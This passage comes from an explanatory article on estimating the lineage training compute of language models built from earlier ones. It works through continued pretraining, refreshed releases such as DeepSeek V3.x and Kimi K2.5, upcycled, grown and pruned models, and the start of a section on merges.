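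The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. Most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves of a known upcycled model, Qwen1.5-MoE, also stayed close to those of its dense parent. Yoon and colleagues acknowledged that Pangu uses a different tokenizer from Qwen, and guessed that Huawei had reinitialized the vectors for the mismatched tokens.

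TMTPost's *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's* (2025) reports that the accusers also pointed to a copyright line in Huawei's code naming "The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on July 5 that it had developed the model from scratch on the company's own Ascend chips and had not continued training anyone else's model. It said it followed open-source licences and marked copyright in its code as they require. That is a reasonable explanation for the copyright line, but not for the correlation.

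Critics on Chinese forums objected that standard deviations are too crude to establish where a model came from. They have a point, because the measure reduces each matrix of millions of numbers to a single one, and many different matrices have the same standard deviation. Yoon and colleagues' own data also show correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family. Many of those models differ in size and were presumably trained separately, so a similar training recipe may be enough to produce similar curves. This makes 0.927 less striking than it looks when compared only with 0.3–0.7.

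Later evaluations of the measure had mixed results. Zhang and Goldstein found that it classified 99.6% of cases correctly on LeaFBench, much better than the critics' objection would suggest. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models. They found that the measure gives high scores to pairs with a common base but couldn't cleanly separate unrelated models from models of different sizes in the same series.

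The correlation makes shared weights a serious possibility, but it doesn't prove Huawei's account false. The analysis disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that an archived copy survives. Alibaba had not commented when TMTPost reported on the dispute. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and Goldstein still list Pangu Pro MoE among models "of unclear origin". Huawei could provide much stronger evidence by releasing training logs and early checkpoints. If it trained the model from random weights, the earliest checkpoints should be close to random and show no relationship to Qwen.

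### Recording an uncertain ancestry

When the evidence doesn't settle whether a model was built from a particular earlier one, the entry for its training compute should be a range, with the reason for it. The low end is the total if the model wasn't built from the earlier one, and the high end is the total if it was.

For Pangu Pro MoE, take 16 billion active parameters and the 13 trillion training tokens that Yoon and colleagues cite from Huawei's documentation. The formula gives 6 × (16 × 10⁹) × (13 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Qwen2.5-14B was the base and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, the inherited compute is 6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The entry could then read:

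> The model's lineage compute is 1.2–2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The low figure assumes the model was trained from scratch, as Huawei says. The high figure adds the full training compute of Qwen2.5-14B, which HonestAGI alleges was the base. Both figures rely on Huawei's token count.

The entry's last sentence matters because the accusers also allege that Huawei's technical report contains fabrications. If they are right, the token count may also be wrong, and the true total could fall outside the range.

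Recording the midpoint, 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as a best estimate would be a mistake, because Huawei either used the Qwen weights or didn't, and on these inputs neither history gives that figure. A researcher who needs a single number for a chart should choose the more likely history and state that assumption. The dispute doesn't matter for some purposes, such as checking whether the model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, because both ends of this range are well below that threshold.

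Sometimes there is no candidate base model. After Cursor's answer about Composer 1, an outsider could have estimated the company's own training compute but would not have known which base model's compute to add. The entry should then give that estimate as a minimum ("at least" so many FLOP) and note that the developer was asked about a base model and neither named one nor ruled one out.

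## Counting continued pretraining and refreshed versions

Even when everyone agrees on the base model, it may be unclear how much of its training the new model inherited. A developer can start from a checkpoint saved before the base model was finished. The new model then inherits none of the training done after that checkpoint. How much this changes the compute count depends on how the developer continued the pretraining.

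### How continued pretraining works

*Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (Liew and Kato, 2025) distinguishes continued pretraining, which typically uses billions of tokens, from instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests and typically uses millions of tokens or fewer. For a given model, the compute formula assigns the same number of FLOP to every token, so training compute is proportional to the number of tokens. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, ten million tokens of instruction tuning take about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while a trillion tokens of continued pretraining take about 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

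Simply training a finished model on new data doesn't work well, partly because of the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually raise the rate quickly at the start of pretraining and then gradually lower, or "decay", it. By the end it is so low that the model learns little from new data. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) therefore tested raising the rate again, or "re-warming" it, on a model with 410 million parameters. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) found that re-warming followed by a second decay helps a model adapt to a new dataset. A higher peak rate helps it adapt further but also makes it forget more of its earlier training.

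To limit forgetting, developers mix some old data into the new, a practice known as replay. Ibrahim and colleagues used 5% replay when the old and new data were both general English text, and 25% when the new data was German. Replayed tokens count toward training compute like any others, so if a developer reports 300 billion tokens of new data and replay made up 25% of the mix, the model trained on 400 billion tokens.

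With these techniques, Ibrahim and colleagues matched the performance of models they had trained from scratch on the old and new data together, at sizes of up to 10 billion parameters. They say this took only a fraction of the compute, which is true if only the added compute is counted. The lineage compute was about the same as for the models trained from scratch, because both had processed about the same number of tokens. The method therefore saves compute for developers who already have the base model. The saving may be smaller for heavily trained base models, since Liew and Kato found that further training helps less the longer the base has already trained.

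### Why the branching point matters

Many developers now use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises, stays constant for most of the run, and falls only in a final stage. This makes it easy to branch off early, because a developer can resume training from any checkpoint in the constant stage without re-warming the learning rate.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese language-model project, describes researchers branching off from the main run when they needed a finished model and lowering the learning rate only on the branch. The main run could continue at the constant rate, so later models from it do not build on that branch's decay stage.

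The rule for counting is to include the base model's training only up to the checkpoint where the new training began. Suppose a developer trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens at a constant rate, then on 2 trillion more during the decay, and releases it as version 1. For version 2, the developer goes back to the checkpoint at 8 trillion tokens and trains on 4 trillion more:

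random weights → (8 trillion tokens) → checkpoint → (2 trillion tokens) → version 1

checkpoint → (4 trillion tokens) → version 2

Version 2's lineage compute covers 12 trillion tokens, or about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding its 4 trillion tokens to version 1's 10 trillion would give 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which wrongly includes compute from a decay stage that did not affect version 2's weights.

The decay can be a large part of training. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Kimi Team trained the model on 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate and another 5.5 trillion during the main decay. A model that branched off just before the decay would inherit 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and one that branched off after it would inherit 3.0 × 10²⁴. Ibrahim and colleagues report that DeepSeek made a version of DeepSeek-V2 that was better at writing code by taking a checkpoint from before the decay in V2's pretraining and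 training it on 6 trillion more tokens, with 30% replay.

The best checkpoint isn't always the latest one. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) describes continued pretraining in which the search results tended to get worse late in the constant stage. The team compared several checkpoints and started the decay from the best, which was not the last. The constant-stage steps after that checkpoint used compute but are not part of the final model's lineage.

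A project's total number of training steps can be misleading. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), about adapting a speech-recognition model, warns that two consecutive jobs of 20,000 steps are generally not equivalent to one of 40,000. A restart may begin from the best intermediate checkpoint instead of the last one, and may also change the learning rate or the order of the data. The project therefore records each continuation as a separate experiment with its own starting point. A compute count also needs that starting point, because if the second job starts from step 15,000 of the first, the final model's lineage contains 35,000 steps rather than 40,000.

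Outside developers usually have less choice of starting checkpoint, because they can use only those that the original developer releases. Kimi Team released the post-trained version of Kimi K2.5, so Composer 2 probably inherits K2.5's post-training as well as its pretraining. Moonshot AI could have given Cursor an earlier checkpoint under their partnership, but neither company seems to have said so.

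### DeepSeek-V3 and two small refreshes

DeepSeek has published enough about its V3 family to follow the count through several releases. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and the company pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The hardware method gives a similar answer. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips for the full training. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 in BF16, so the chip hours and the compute estimate imply a utilisation of about 33%, which is plausible.

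To make V3.1, DeepSeek continued pretraining on 839 billion tokens, with 630 billion in sequences of about 32,000 tokens and 209 billion in sequences of about 128,000. In the model card, DeepSeek calls this a "two-phase long context extension" (training that lets the model handle longer texts), a name that makes it sound minor. By the formula, the extra training added 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

The card says V3.1 started from "the original V3 base checkpoint", which could mean V3 before or after its own, shorter extension. The card's multiples (V3.1 used ten times as many tokens in one phase and 3.3 times as many in the other) imply that V3's extension used about 126 billion tokens. Including it changes the total by only about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or less than 1%.

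DeepSeek then released V3.2-Exp, which uses a cheaper form of attention. Normally, each token in a text attends to every earlier token. In V3.2-Exp, a small added component called an indexer selects 2,048 of them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes two stages of continued pretraining:

1. DeepSeek froze the rest of the model and trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens. The full factor of 6 is too high here, because training skips most of the backward pass, but even with it this stage comes to less than 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.
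2. DeepSeek trained the whole model on 943.7 billion tokens, which took about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

The totals before post-training are:

| Release | Started from | Added compute | Lineage compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | Random weights | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V3.1 | V3 base checkpoint | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V3.2-Exp | V3.1-Terminus base checkpoint | 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

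V3.1-Terminus was the last version of V3.1. The table assumes that it had no further pretraining of its own, since DeepSeek doesn't mention any.

The V3.1 figure is probably too low, because the formula omits the part of attention compute that grows with the length of the text. *Kimi K2* offers a way to estimate the shortfall. Kimi Team calculated that doubling K2's attention heads from 64 to 128 would raise the compute needed to run it by 83% at a length of 128,000 tokens. The existing 64 heads must therefore use about 83% of the compute at that length, nearly five times as much as everything else.

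DeepSeek-V3 has a similar design with 128 heads. Scaling Kimi Team's figure to V3, and allowing for early tokens in each sequence having less text before them, suggests that the formula's result should be multiplied by about two for the 32,000-token phase and five for the 128,000-token phase. V3.1's added compute would then be roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 15% of V3's pretraining instead of 6%. This rough estimate assumes that DeepSeek computed attention across each whole sequence. The formula should undercount V3.2-Exp's compute by less at the same length because most of that model's attention covers only the selected tokens.

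The compute used for post-training is harder to estimate. DeepSeek released the final V3.2 in December 2025, with the same architecture as V3.2-Exp. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a post-training compute budget of more than 10% of the compute used for pretraining. If "pretraining" here means V3's original pretraining, the budget was at least 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is more than the formula gives for either round of continued pretraining. Adding the whole budget would bring the lineage total to at least 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

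Some of that budget probably doesn't belong in the lineage. DeepSeek first used large amounts of reinforcement learning to train specialist models for areas such as mathematics and programming, then trained the final model on their outputs. The final model took no weights from the specialists, so their compute is excluded for the same reason as a distillation teacher's. DeepSeek doesn't say how it split the budget between the specialists and the final model. If the 10% figure is about right, the final V3.2's lineage compute is therefore between 3.7 and 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

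V3.1's post-training does not count toward the totals for V3.2-Exp and V3.2, because both models descend from a base checkpoint that DeepSeek saved before that post-training began. Adding up all the compute DeepSeek used for each successive release would wrongly include it. DeepSeek gives no compute figure for this post-training.

### Kimi K2.5 and a second pretraining run

Kimi K2.5 looks like a similar kind of update, but its main run of further training took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as K2's pretraining. The estimate for K2 rises slightly, to 3.0 × 10²⁴, because *Kimi K2* gives 15.5 trillion tokens instead of the rounded figure in the K2.5 report. Together the two runs took about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The remaining stages of K2.5's pretraining add little. Two long-context stages, of 500 billion and 200 billion tokens, add 1.3 × 10²³ by the formula, and perhaps two or three times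 that once attention over long texts is included. Kimi Team also trained the image encoder separately on a trillion tokens, but the formula gives only 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for this because the encoder started from a version of SigLIP with about 400 million parameters. Kimi Team passed the training signal through a small language model too, which would add somewhat more but leave this stage below 1% of the total.

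Kimi Team started K2.5 from a "near-end" K2 checkpoint, but it isn't clear exactly where in K2's training that was. After the main decay, Kimi Team trained K2 on another 400 billion tokens at a still lower learning rate, then on 60 billion tokens of longer text. If K2.5 branched off before these stages, their compute doesn't count toward its lineage. The two stages took only about 9 × 10²² FLOP, so K2.5's lineage compute before post-training is about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP either way. If Kimi Team had written only "a K2 checkpoint", K2.5 could have branched off before the main decay, and the total could have been about 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP lower.

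The doubling also affects estimates for Composer 2, which was built on K2.5. Cursor's Lee Robinson put the base model's share of the compute at about a quarter. If he was counting all 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Cursor added about 1.8 × 10²⁵, for a lineage total of 2.4 × 10²⁵. If he was counting only the K2.5 refresh, Cursor added about 9 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.5 × 10²⁵. Both totals are above 10²⁵, but the two estimates of Cursor's own training differ by a factor of two.

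### When a version deserves its own entry

Dividing added compute by inherited compute is the simplest way to tell a small refresh from a second pretraining run. If the number of active parameters hasn't changed and the texts are similar in length, this equals the ratio of the token counts. An error in the parameter count cancels out, so the ratio is often more reliable than either total. Before post-training, the token ratio is about 6% for both V3.1 and V3.2-Exp, and about 100% for K2.5.

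For most purposes a 6% change is too small to matter, since even a good outside estimate can be wrong by a factor of three. It does matter for a model just below a legal threshold, because a 6% refresh would take a model from 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to just over 10²⁵. Small refreshes also add up, so it is better to compare each new version with the last fully counted one than with its immediate predecessor.

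Suppose a database gives a version its own entry only when the compute added since the last entry reaches 10%. By the formula, V3.1 would not get an entry, but V3.2-Exp would, because the two refreshes together added 12%. This rule would be a poor guide to ability, because it would leave out the version that improved more. V3.1 scored 66.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while DeepSeek reports 45.4% for the March 2025 update of V3. DeepSeek credits post-training for V3.1's improvement in this kind of work. V3.2-Exp performed about the same as V3.1-Terminus, because its extra training was meant to make processing long texts more efficient.

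Alongside the final V3.2, DeepSeek trained V3.2-Speciale, using only reasoning data in post-training and penalising long answers less. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that V3.2-Speciale reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The two models share all their pretraining, so their lineage compute may be nearly the same, but a reader interested in mathematical ability would want to see both.

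It therefore makes more sense to give every release with new weights its own entry and mark small updates as refreshes. Each entry should name the starting checkpoint and list added compute and lineage compute separately. Researchers can then leave out refreshes when plotting the growth of training compute and keep them when studying models' abilities. Adding up the lineage totals would count V3's pretraining three times, because it is included in all three rows of the table above.

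Versions with separate entries may still count as one model in law. The European Commission, for instance, treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle.

A change in size is good evidence that a new version is more than a refresh, because plain continued pretraining leaves the number of parameters the same. DeepSeek's V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters, compared with V3's 37 billion, so it can't simply be V3 with more training. It could in principle have inherited some of V3's weights through pruning or a similar method, and its entry should say so if DeepSeek reports that.

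### When the developer discloses neither base nor tokens

Developers of closed models often don't disclose which checkpoint they started from or how many tokens they trained on. An outsider can still estimate a range for the total compute by calculating it for each plausible training history.

Suppose a company releases version 2 of a closed model six months after version 1, at the same price and speed. Outside researchers put version 1 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They also believe that the company could have used at most 20,000 H100 chips for 60 days on version 2. At 40% utilisation, that comes to:

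20,000 × 5,184,000 seconds × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If version 2 is version 1 with a little more post-training, its lineage compute is only slightly above 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company instead used all the available chips to continue training version 1, the total is about 6 × 10²⁵. If it started again from random weights, none of version 1's compute counts, and the total is at most 4.1 × 10²⁵. The minimum for a new model is less certain, but the unchanged price and speed suggest that version 2 is similar in size to version 1. A company probably wouldn't train a successor of that size on much less data, so 2 × 10²⁵ is a reasonable minimum. The entry can give a range of 2–6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and explain which training history would produce each end.

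That range leaves out the error in the estimate for version 1. If the estimate is good to within a factor of three, the true figure for version 1 could be anywhere from 7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵, and the range for version 2 widens to about 7 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁶. Both ranges are worth recording because different evidence would reduce each source of uncertainty. A statement that version 2 uses the same base checkpoint would remove most of the uncertainty about its history, while a token count for version 1 would reduce the error in version 1's figure.

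Other public information can make some histories more likely. If version 2 knows about events that happened after version 1's training data ends, the company probably did some new pretraining, though it might instead have taught the model a little recent material during post-training. A change in the tokenizer makes a fresh start more likely but doesn't prove one. The time between releases can understate the time spent on version 2, because the company may have branched it off long before version 1 came out. The limit on chips should therefore cover the whole period when the work could have happened. If outsiders can't estimate that period, the entry should give a minimum and no maximum.

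## Counting upcycled, enlarged and pruned models

Unlike continued pretraining, upcycling, growing and pruning usually change the number of active parameters partway through, so the count needs a separate term for each stretch of training at a fixed size:

lineage compute ≈ 6 × (N₁ × D₁ + N₂ × D₂ + …)

Here N is the number of active parameters during a stretch of training and D is the number of tokens. This method works well for upcycled and enlarged models. It is less clear whether a pruned model, which keeps only some of the old weights, should inherit all of their compute.

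### How upcycling works

Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Upcycling*, turned dense models into mixture-of-experts models as follows:

1. Take the feed-forward layers of the dense model, which process each token on its own, and choose which to convert. Komatsuzaki and colleagues usually converted half of them.
2. Copy each chosen layer several times. Each copy becomes an expert, and 32 experts per layer worked well.
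3. Add a router with random weights to each group of experts.
4. Copy all the other weights unchanged, including the attention layers.
5. Continue training.

All the experts in a layer start out identical, so it doesn't matter that an untrained router picks among them more or less at random. If it gives one expert a weight of 0.7 and another 0.3, the weighted sum of their outputs equals the output of the original layer. The new model therefore starts with the dense model's performance. In *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, upcycled models started with lower error when the dense model had trained on more tokens.

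This works only if the router's weights add up to one. Otherwise the layer's output is too large or too small, and performance drops until further training repairs it. Komatsuzaki and colleagues forced the weights to add up to one, which helped their image models but hurt their language models.

Newer models often use experts that are smaller than the original layer, and these need more care. A dense layer adds the outputs of all its parts, so a token must pass through one copy of each part to get the same result. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a simple case in which the developer cuts a layer into two halves and makes two copies of each. Duplicating the router's starting weights in the same pattern ensures that every token initially goes to one copy of each half.

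For a single conversion, the count has two terms:

lineage compute ≈ 6 × dense parameters × first-stage tokens + 6 × active parameters × second-stage tokens

*Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* uses a design in which feed-forward layers hold about three quarters of the dense model's parameters, excluding the tables of token vectors. If the dense model has 1 billion parameters, replacing each feed-forward layer with eight experts, two of them active for each token, gives 6.25 billion parameters in total and 1.75 billion active. Each token then takes 1.75 times as much compute as in the dense model, or about the same amount if only one expert is active.

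In some designs the experts choose the tokens, so one token may pass through several experts and another through none. The formula must then use the average number of active parameters per token.

### The original experiments

Komatsuzaki and colleagues upcycled three sizes of Google's T5 language model and several Vision Transformers, which classify images. They compared each upcycled model with the dense model it was built from, trained for longer, and compared some with a mixture-of-experts model trained from scratch. They measured training in chip time instead of FLOP, and expressed the extra training as a share of the chip time already used to train the dense model, its "sunk cost".

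The upcycled T5-Large and T5-Base scored 1.5 to 2 points higher than their dense counterparts on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, after extra training that used 46% and 55%, respectively, of the compute of their original training. For one image model, gaining a point of accuracy took 13% extra training with upcycling and 58% without it.

A mixture-of-experts language model trained from scratch needed about 120% of the original model's training compute to catch up with the upcycled one. By then the upcycled model had used the same amount in additional training. With the original model's training included, the upcycled model's lineage total was about 220%, compared with 120% for the model trained from scratch.

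### Qwen2-57B-A14B and four ways to get it wrong

Alibaba's Qwen2-57B-A14B has 57 billion parameters, of which 14 billion are active. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2 Technical Report*, state that they built it from Qwen2-7B, which they had trained on 7 trillion tokens, and then trained it on 4.5 trillion more. Assuming they started from the finished 7B model, the count is:

- Inherited compute: 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (7 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP
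- Added compute: 6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (4.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP
- Lineage compute: about 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP

The "7B" in the base model's name happens to be a good figure for this purpose. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 6.5 billion parameters for Qwen2-7B outside its two tables of token vectors, and each table holds about 0.54 billion. The model only looks up entries in the input table, which takes almost no arithmetic, but it multiplies by the whole output table. Adding the output table to the 6.5 billion gives about 7.0 billion parameters that the model multiplies by for each token.

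The table below shows how much common mistakes change the result.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct count | 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Leave out the dense stage | 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Use the new model's active parameters for both stages | 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Use total parameters in the second stage | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Multiply the inherited compute by 64 experts | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The dense stage is easy to leave out here, because the report's table of models lists 4.5 trillion "trained tokens" for the mixture-of-experts model. A reader who puts that number into the formula misses 44% of the compute.

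Multiplying the dense model's compute by the number of experts is the worst of these errors, and would put the model above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in European law. Each of the 64 experts that the router chooses between contains weights from the dense model, but Alibaba trained that model only once, and copying weights takes no training. The graph of the model's history therefore has a single arrow for the dense stage, however many copies the developer made afterwards.

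To make the experts, Yang and colleagues shuffled the units in copies of each feed-forward layer, cut out experts about a seventh as wide as the original, and replaced half of each expert's weights with random numbers. This encourages the experts to learn different things, but it also means that much of the new model started out random. The count above still includes all of Qwen2-7B's training. The argument for including it all is the same as for pruned models, discussed below.

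### Marco-MoE, a recent example

*Marco-MoE* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) documents the upcycling of two multilingual models in much more detail. Both started from Qwen3-0.6B, a dense model with 0.6 billion parameters, and trained on another 5.1 trillion tokens. Marco-Nano has 8 billion parameters, of which only 0.6 billion are active, and Marco-Mini has 17.3 billion, of which only 0.86 billion are active.

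The difference in active parameters comes from the size of the experts. The dense model's feed-forward layers are 3,072 units wide. In Marco-Nano, each token uses eight experts of 384 units, for the same total width. In Marco-Mini, each token uses eight experts of 768 units, for twice the width.

If Alibaba trained Qwen3-0.6B on the full 36 trillion tokens that Jiang and colleagues cite for the Qwen3 family, the count for Marco-Mini is:

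6 × (0.6 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) + 6 × (0.86 × 10⁹) × (5.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ + 2.6 × 10²² ≈ 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP

Jiang and colleagues report exactly 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP, so they almost certainly included the inherited compute. For Marco-Nano the same method gives 1.48 × 10²³, only about 6% above the 1.40 × 10²³ they report. The reason for the gap isn't obvious.

Another variant, Marco-Mini-Global, covers 64 languages instead of 29. Jiang and colleagues made it by training Marco-Mini's checkpoint at 4.1 trillion tokens on 1.4 trillion more. Its second stage therefore totals 5.5 trillion tokens, and the formula gives 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP, which again matches the published figure. Adding the 1.4 trillion tokens to Marco-Mini's full 5.1 trillion would have given 1.63 × 10²³ FLOP.

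Inherited compute makes up 83% of Marco-Mini's total, compared with 44% for Qwen2-57B-A14B. This affects the paper's main comparison. Marco-Mini averaged 63.7 on English benchmarks, and the dense Qwen3-4B, which was trained with 8.64 × 10²³ FLOP, averaged 63.3. Marco-Mini used 18% as much compute as Qwen3-4B if inherited compute is counted, and 3% if it is not. Leaving it out would make the new design look about six times more efficient.

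### Growing a model in stages

Unlike upcycling, growing doesn't have to start from a dense model. Developers can make a model deeper by stacking a second copy of its layers on top of the first (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3) or by repeating each layer in place (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3). They can make a mixture-of-experts model wider by adding experts.

In *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025), Wang, Ding and colleagues found that repeating layers in place works better once the small model has trained past roughly 20 tokens per active parameter. To add experts, they copied the existing ones along with their router weights and added a little random noise so the copies could learn different things. They also doubled the number of experts each token uses.

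Their largest experiment started with a model of about 17 billion parameters. They doubled its layers to get a 35-billion-parameter model, then doubled its experts to get 70 billion:

| Stage | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17B | 2.17 billion | 600 billion | 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 35B | 3.52 billion | 300 billion | 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 70B | 5.64 billion | 100 billion | 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
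| Total | | 1 trillion | 1.75 × 10²² FLOP |

Applying the final model's 5.64 billion active parameters to all one trillion tokens would give 3.4 × 10²² FLOP, nearly twice the correct total. Counting only the last two stages, on the grounds that the first had already produced a finished model, would give too low a total. Wang and colleagues' main result is a 10.6% improvement in accuracy over training from scratch with the same additional compute, but the grown model also benefited from the first stage, which was 45% of its lineage total.

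Sometimes the early stage adds little compute. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 14-layer model on tens of billions of tokens, then stacking it to make the 28-layer model for the main run. Even 90 billion tokens at half the size would add less than 1% to the compute of a main run of 5 trillion tokens. The developers also continued the small model's sample counter into the main run, so the final token count probably already includes the early tokens, in which case adding them again would count them twice.

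Each additional growth stage adds a term to the sum. *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) tested growing a 6-layer model to 12 layers and then to 24, which takes three terms. Growing the model in a single step averaged 2.4 points higher in accuracy after 100 billion tokens.

The base model may also be a mixture of experts that was itself built from earlier models. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model made by expanding the experts of Intern-S1. The first term of its compute count should use Intern-S1's active parameters, and the total should include the training compute of any models Intern-S1 was built from.

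### Pruning and the 405-billion-parameter parent

Developers usually prune a model to make it cheaper to run. In *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), Nvidia describes cutting Meta's Llama 3.1 405B down to 253 billion parameters to make Llama-Nemotron Ultra. The work had four main steps:

1. For each block of the original model, Nvidia built cheaper alternatives, for example without the attention layer or with a feed-forward layer as little as 10% as wide. It trained each alternative separately to imitate the original block.
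2. An optimisation program chose one version of each block, aiming for the best quality within limits on speed and memory.
3. Where removing attention had left several feed-forward layers in a row, Nvidia merged them into fewer, wider layers that can run in parallel.
4. Nvidia trained the assembled model on 65 billion tokens with distillation, then on 88 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining data.

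The formula gives 6 × (253 × 10⁹) × (153 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP for the last step. The usual figure for Llama 3.1 405B's pretraining is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the last step used 0.6% as much compute as the model inherited.

The figure of 0.6% leaves out some of Nvidia's work. If the 405B model was the teacher during distillation, running it on 65 billion tokens took another 5 × 10²² FLOP. Nvidia also used 140,000 H100-hours on reinforcement learning for reasoning. At 40% utilisation that would be 2 × 10²³ FLOP, but the true figure is probably lower because the model spent most of the time writing answers, which uses chips less efficiently. The fine-tuning data had 33 million examples, and each pass through them would add 5 × 10²² FLOP for every 1,000 tokens in the average example. Training the alternative blocks adds an unknown amount, although the ones Nvidia rejected don't count toward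 the lineage. Including all this probably brings the added compute to 1–2% of the inherited compute, still far below the one-third share in the European Commission's guidelines.

So nearly the whole lineage total depends on how much of the 405B model's compute Ultra inherits. Ultra has 62% as many parameters as the 405B model. If it inherits compute in the same proportion, the inherited part is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10²⁵.

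The smaller figure has some merit. Meta used some of its compute to adjust weights that Ultra doesn't contain, and the Frontier Model Forum leaves discarded branches out of its count for a similar reason. Counting everything also gives absurd results in extreme cases. Suppose a developer keeps only the table of token vectors from the 405B model and trains everything else from random weights with 10²² FLOP. The lineage total would be 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the model would probably be about as capable as any other model trained with 10²² FLOP.

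Discarded branches are a poor comparison, though, because they have no effect on the final weights, whereas the parts that Nvidia removed were active throughout Meta's training. Every adjustment to a surviving weight depended on the output of the whole network, so Meta couldn't have produced the same 253 billion parameters by training them alone with 62% of the compute.

Ultra's test results also support the full count. After the 153 billion tokens of further training, but before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, it scored 88.1 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, compared with 88.6 for the 405B model. On the mathematics test MATH500, it scored 80.4, compared with 69.6. The new training data may explain the gain in mathematics, but 0.6% extra compute could hardly have restored the model's general knowledge if pruning had destroyed over a third of it.

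A proportional rule would also be easy to exploit. A developer could train a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, prune a fifth of its parameters with little loss of ability, and report 9.6 × 10²⁴, just under a threshold of 10²⁵.

It is also unclear whether a proportional rule should use total or active parameters. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) describes a model that Nvidia made from its mixture-of-experts model Nemotron-3-Super. Nvidia pruned the expert layers by different amounts and left the attention layers untouched. Removing whole experts lowers the total number of parameters but need not change the number that each token uses, called the active parameters. A model could therefore keep 60% of its total parameters and 100% of its active ones, and the rule would give 60% or 100% depending on which it used.

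The entry for a model like Ultra should therefore include all of the inherited compute and record how much of the parent survives. The same goes for Qwen2-57B-A14B, because the weights that Alibaba kept in its experts came from all of Qwen2-7B's training. When a developer reuses only a small component, such as a table of token vectors, the entry should list that component's inherited compute separately, so that readers can leave it out when they compare models' abilities. These cases have no natural boundary between them, so a database would have to set one, perhaps at half of the parent's parameters. Ultra would be above that line, and its entry would give a lineage total of 3.8–3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and note that it kept about 62% of its parent's size.

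## Counting shared ancestors once: merged models and database totals

A merged model has several parents, which often share most of their training. Adding up the parents' totals counts the shared part once for each parent. The same mistake is easy to make when totaling a database of models, because the compute in one row may already include the compute in another.

### Ways to merge models

The simplest merge averages checkpoints from a single training run. The developer saves the weights at several points late in the run and takes the mean of each weight, which smooths out some of the random variation between training steps.

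Developers can also average siblings, which are copies of one model that they fine-tuned separately, for example on code and on mathematics. Each sibling gets a share, and the shares add up to one:

merged weights = w₁ × sibling 1 + w₂ × sibling 2 + …

Another method works with differences from the common base. Subtracting the base model's weights from a sibling's leaves a "task vector", which represents what the fine-tuning changed. The developer then adds several of these to the base:

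merged weights = base + λ₁ × (sibling 1 − base) + λ₂ × (sibling 2 − base) + …

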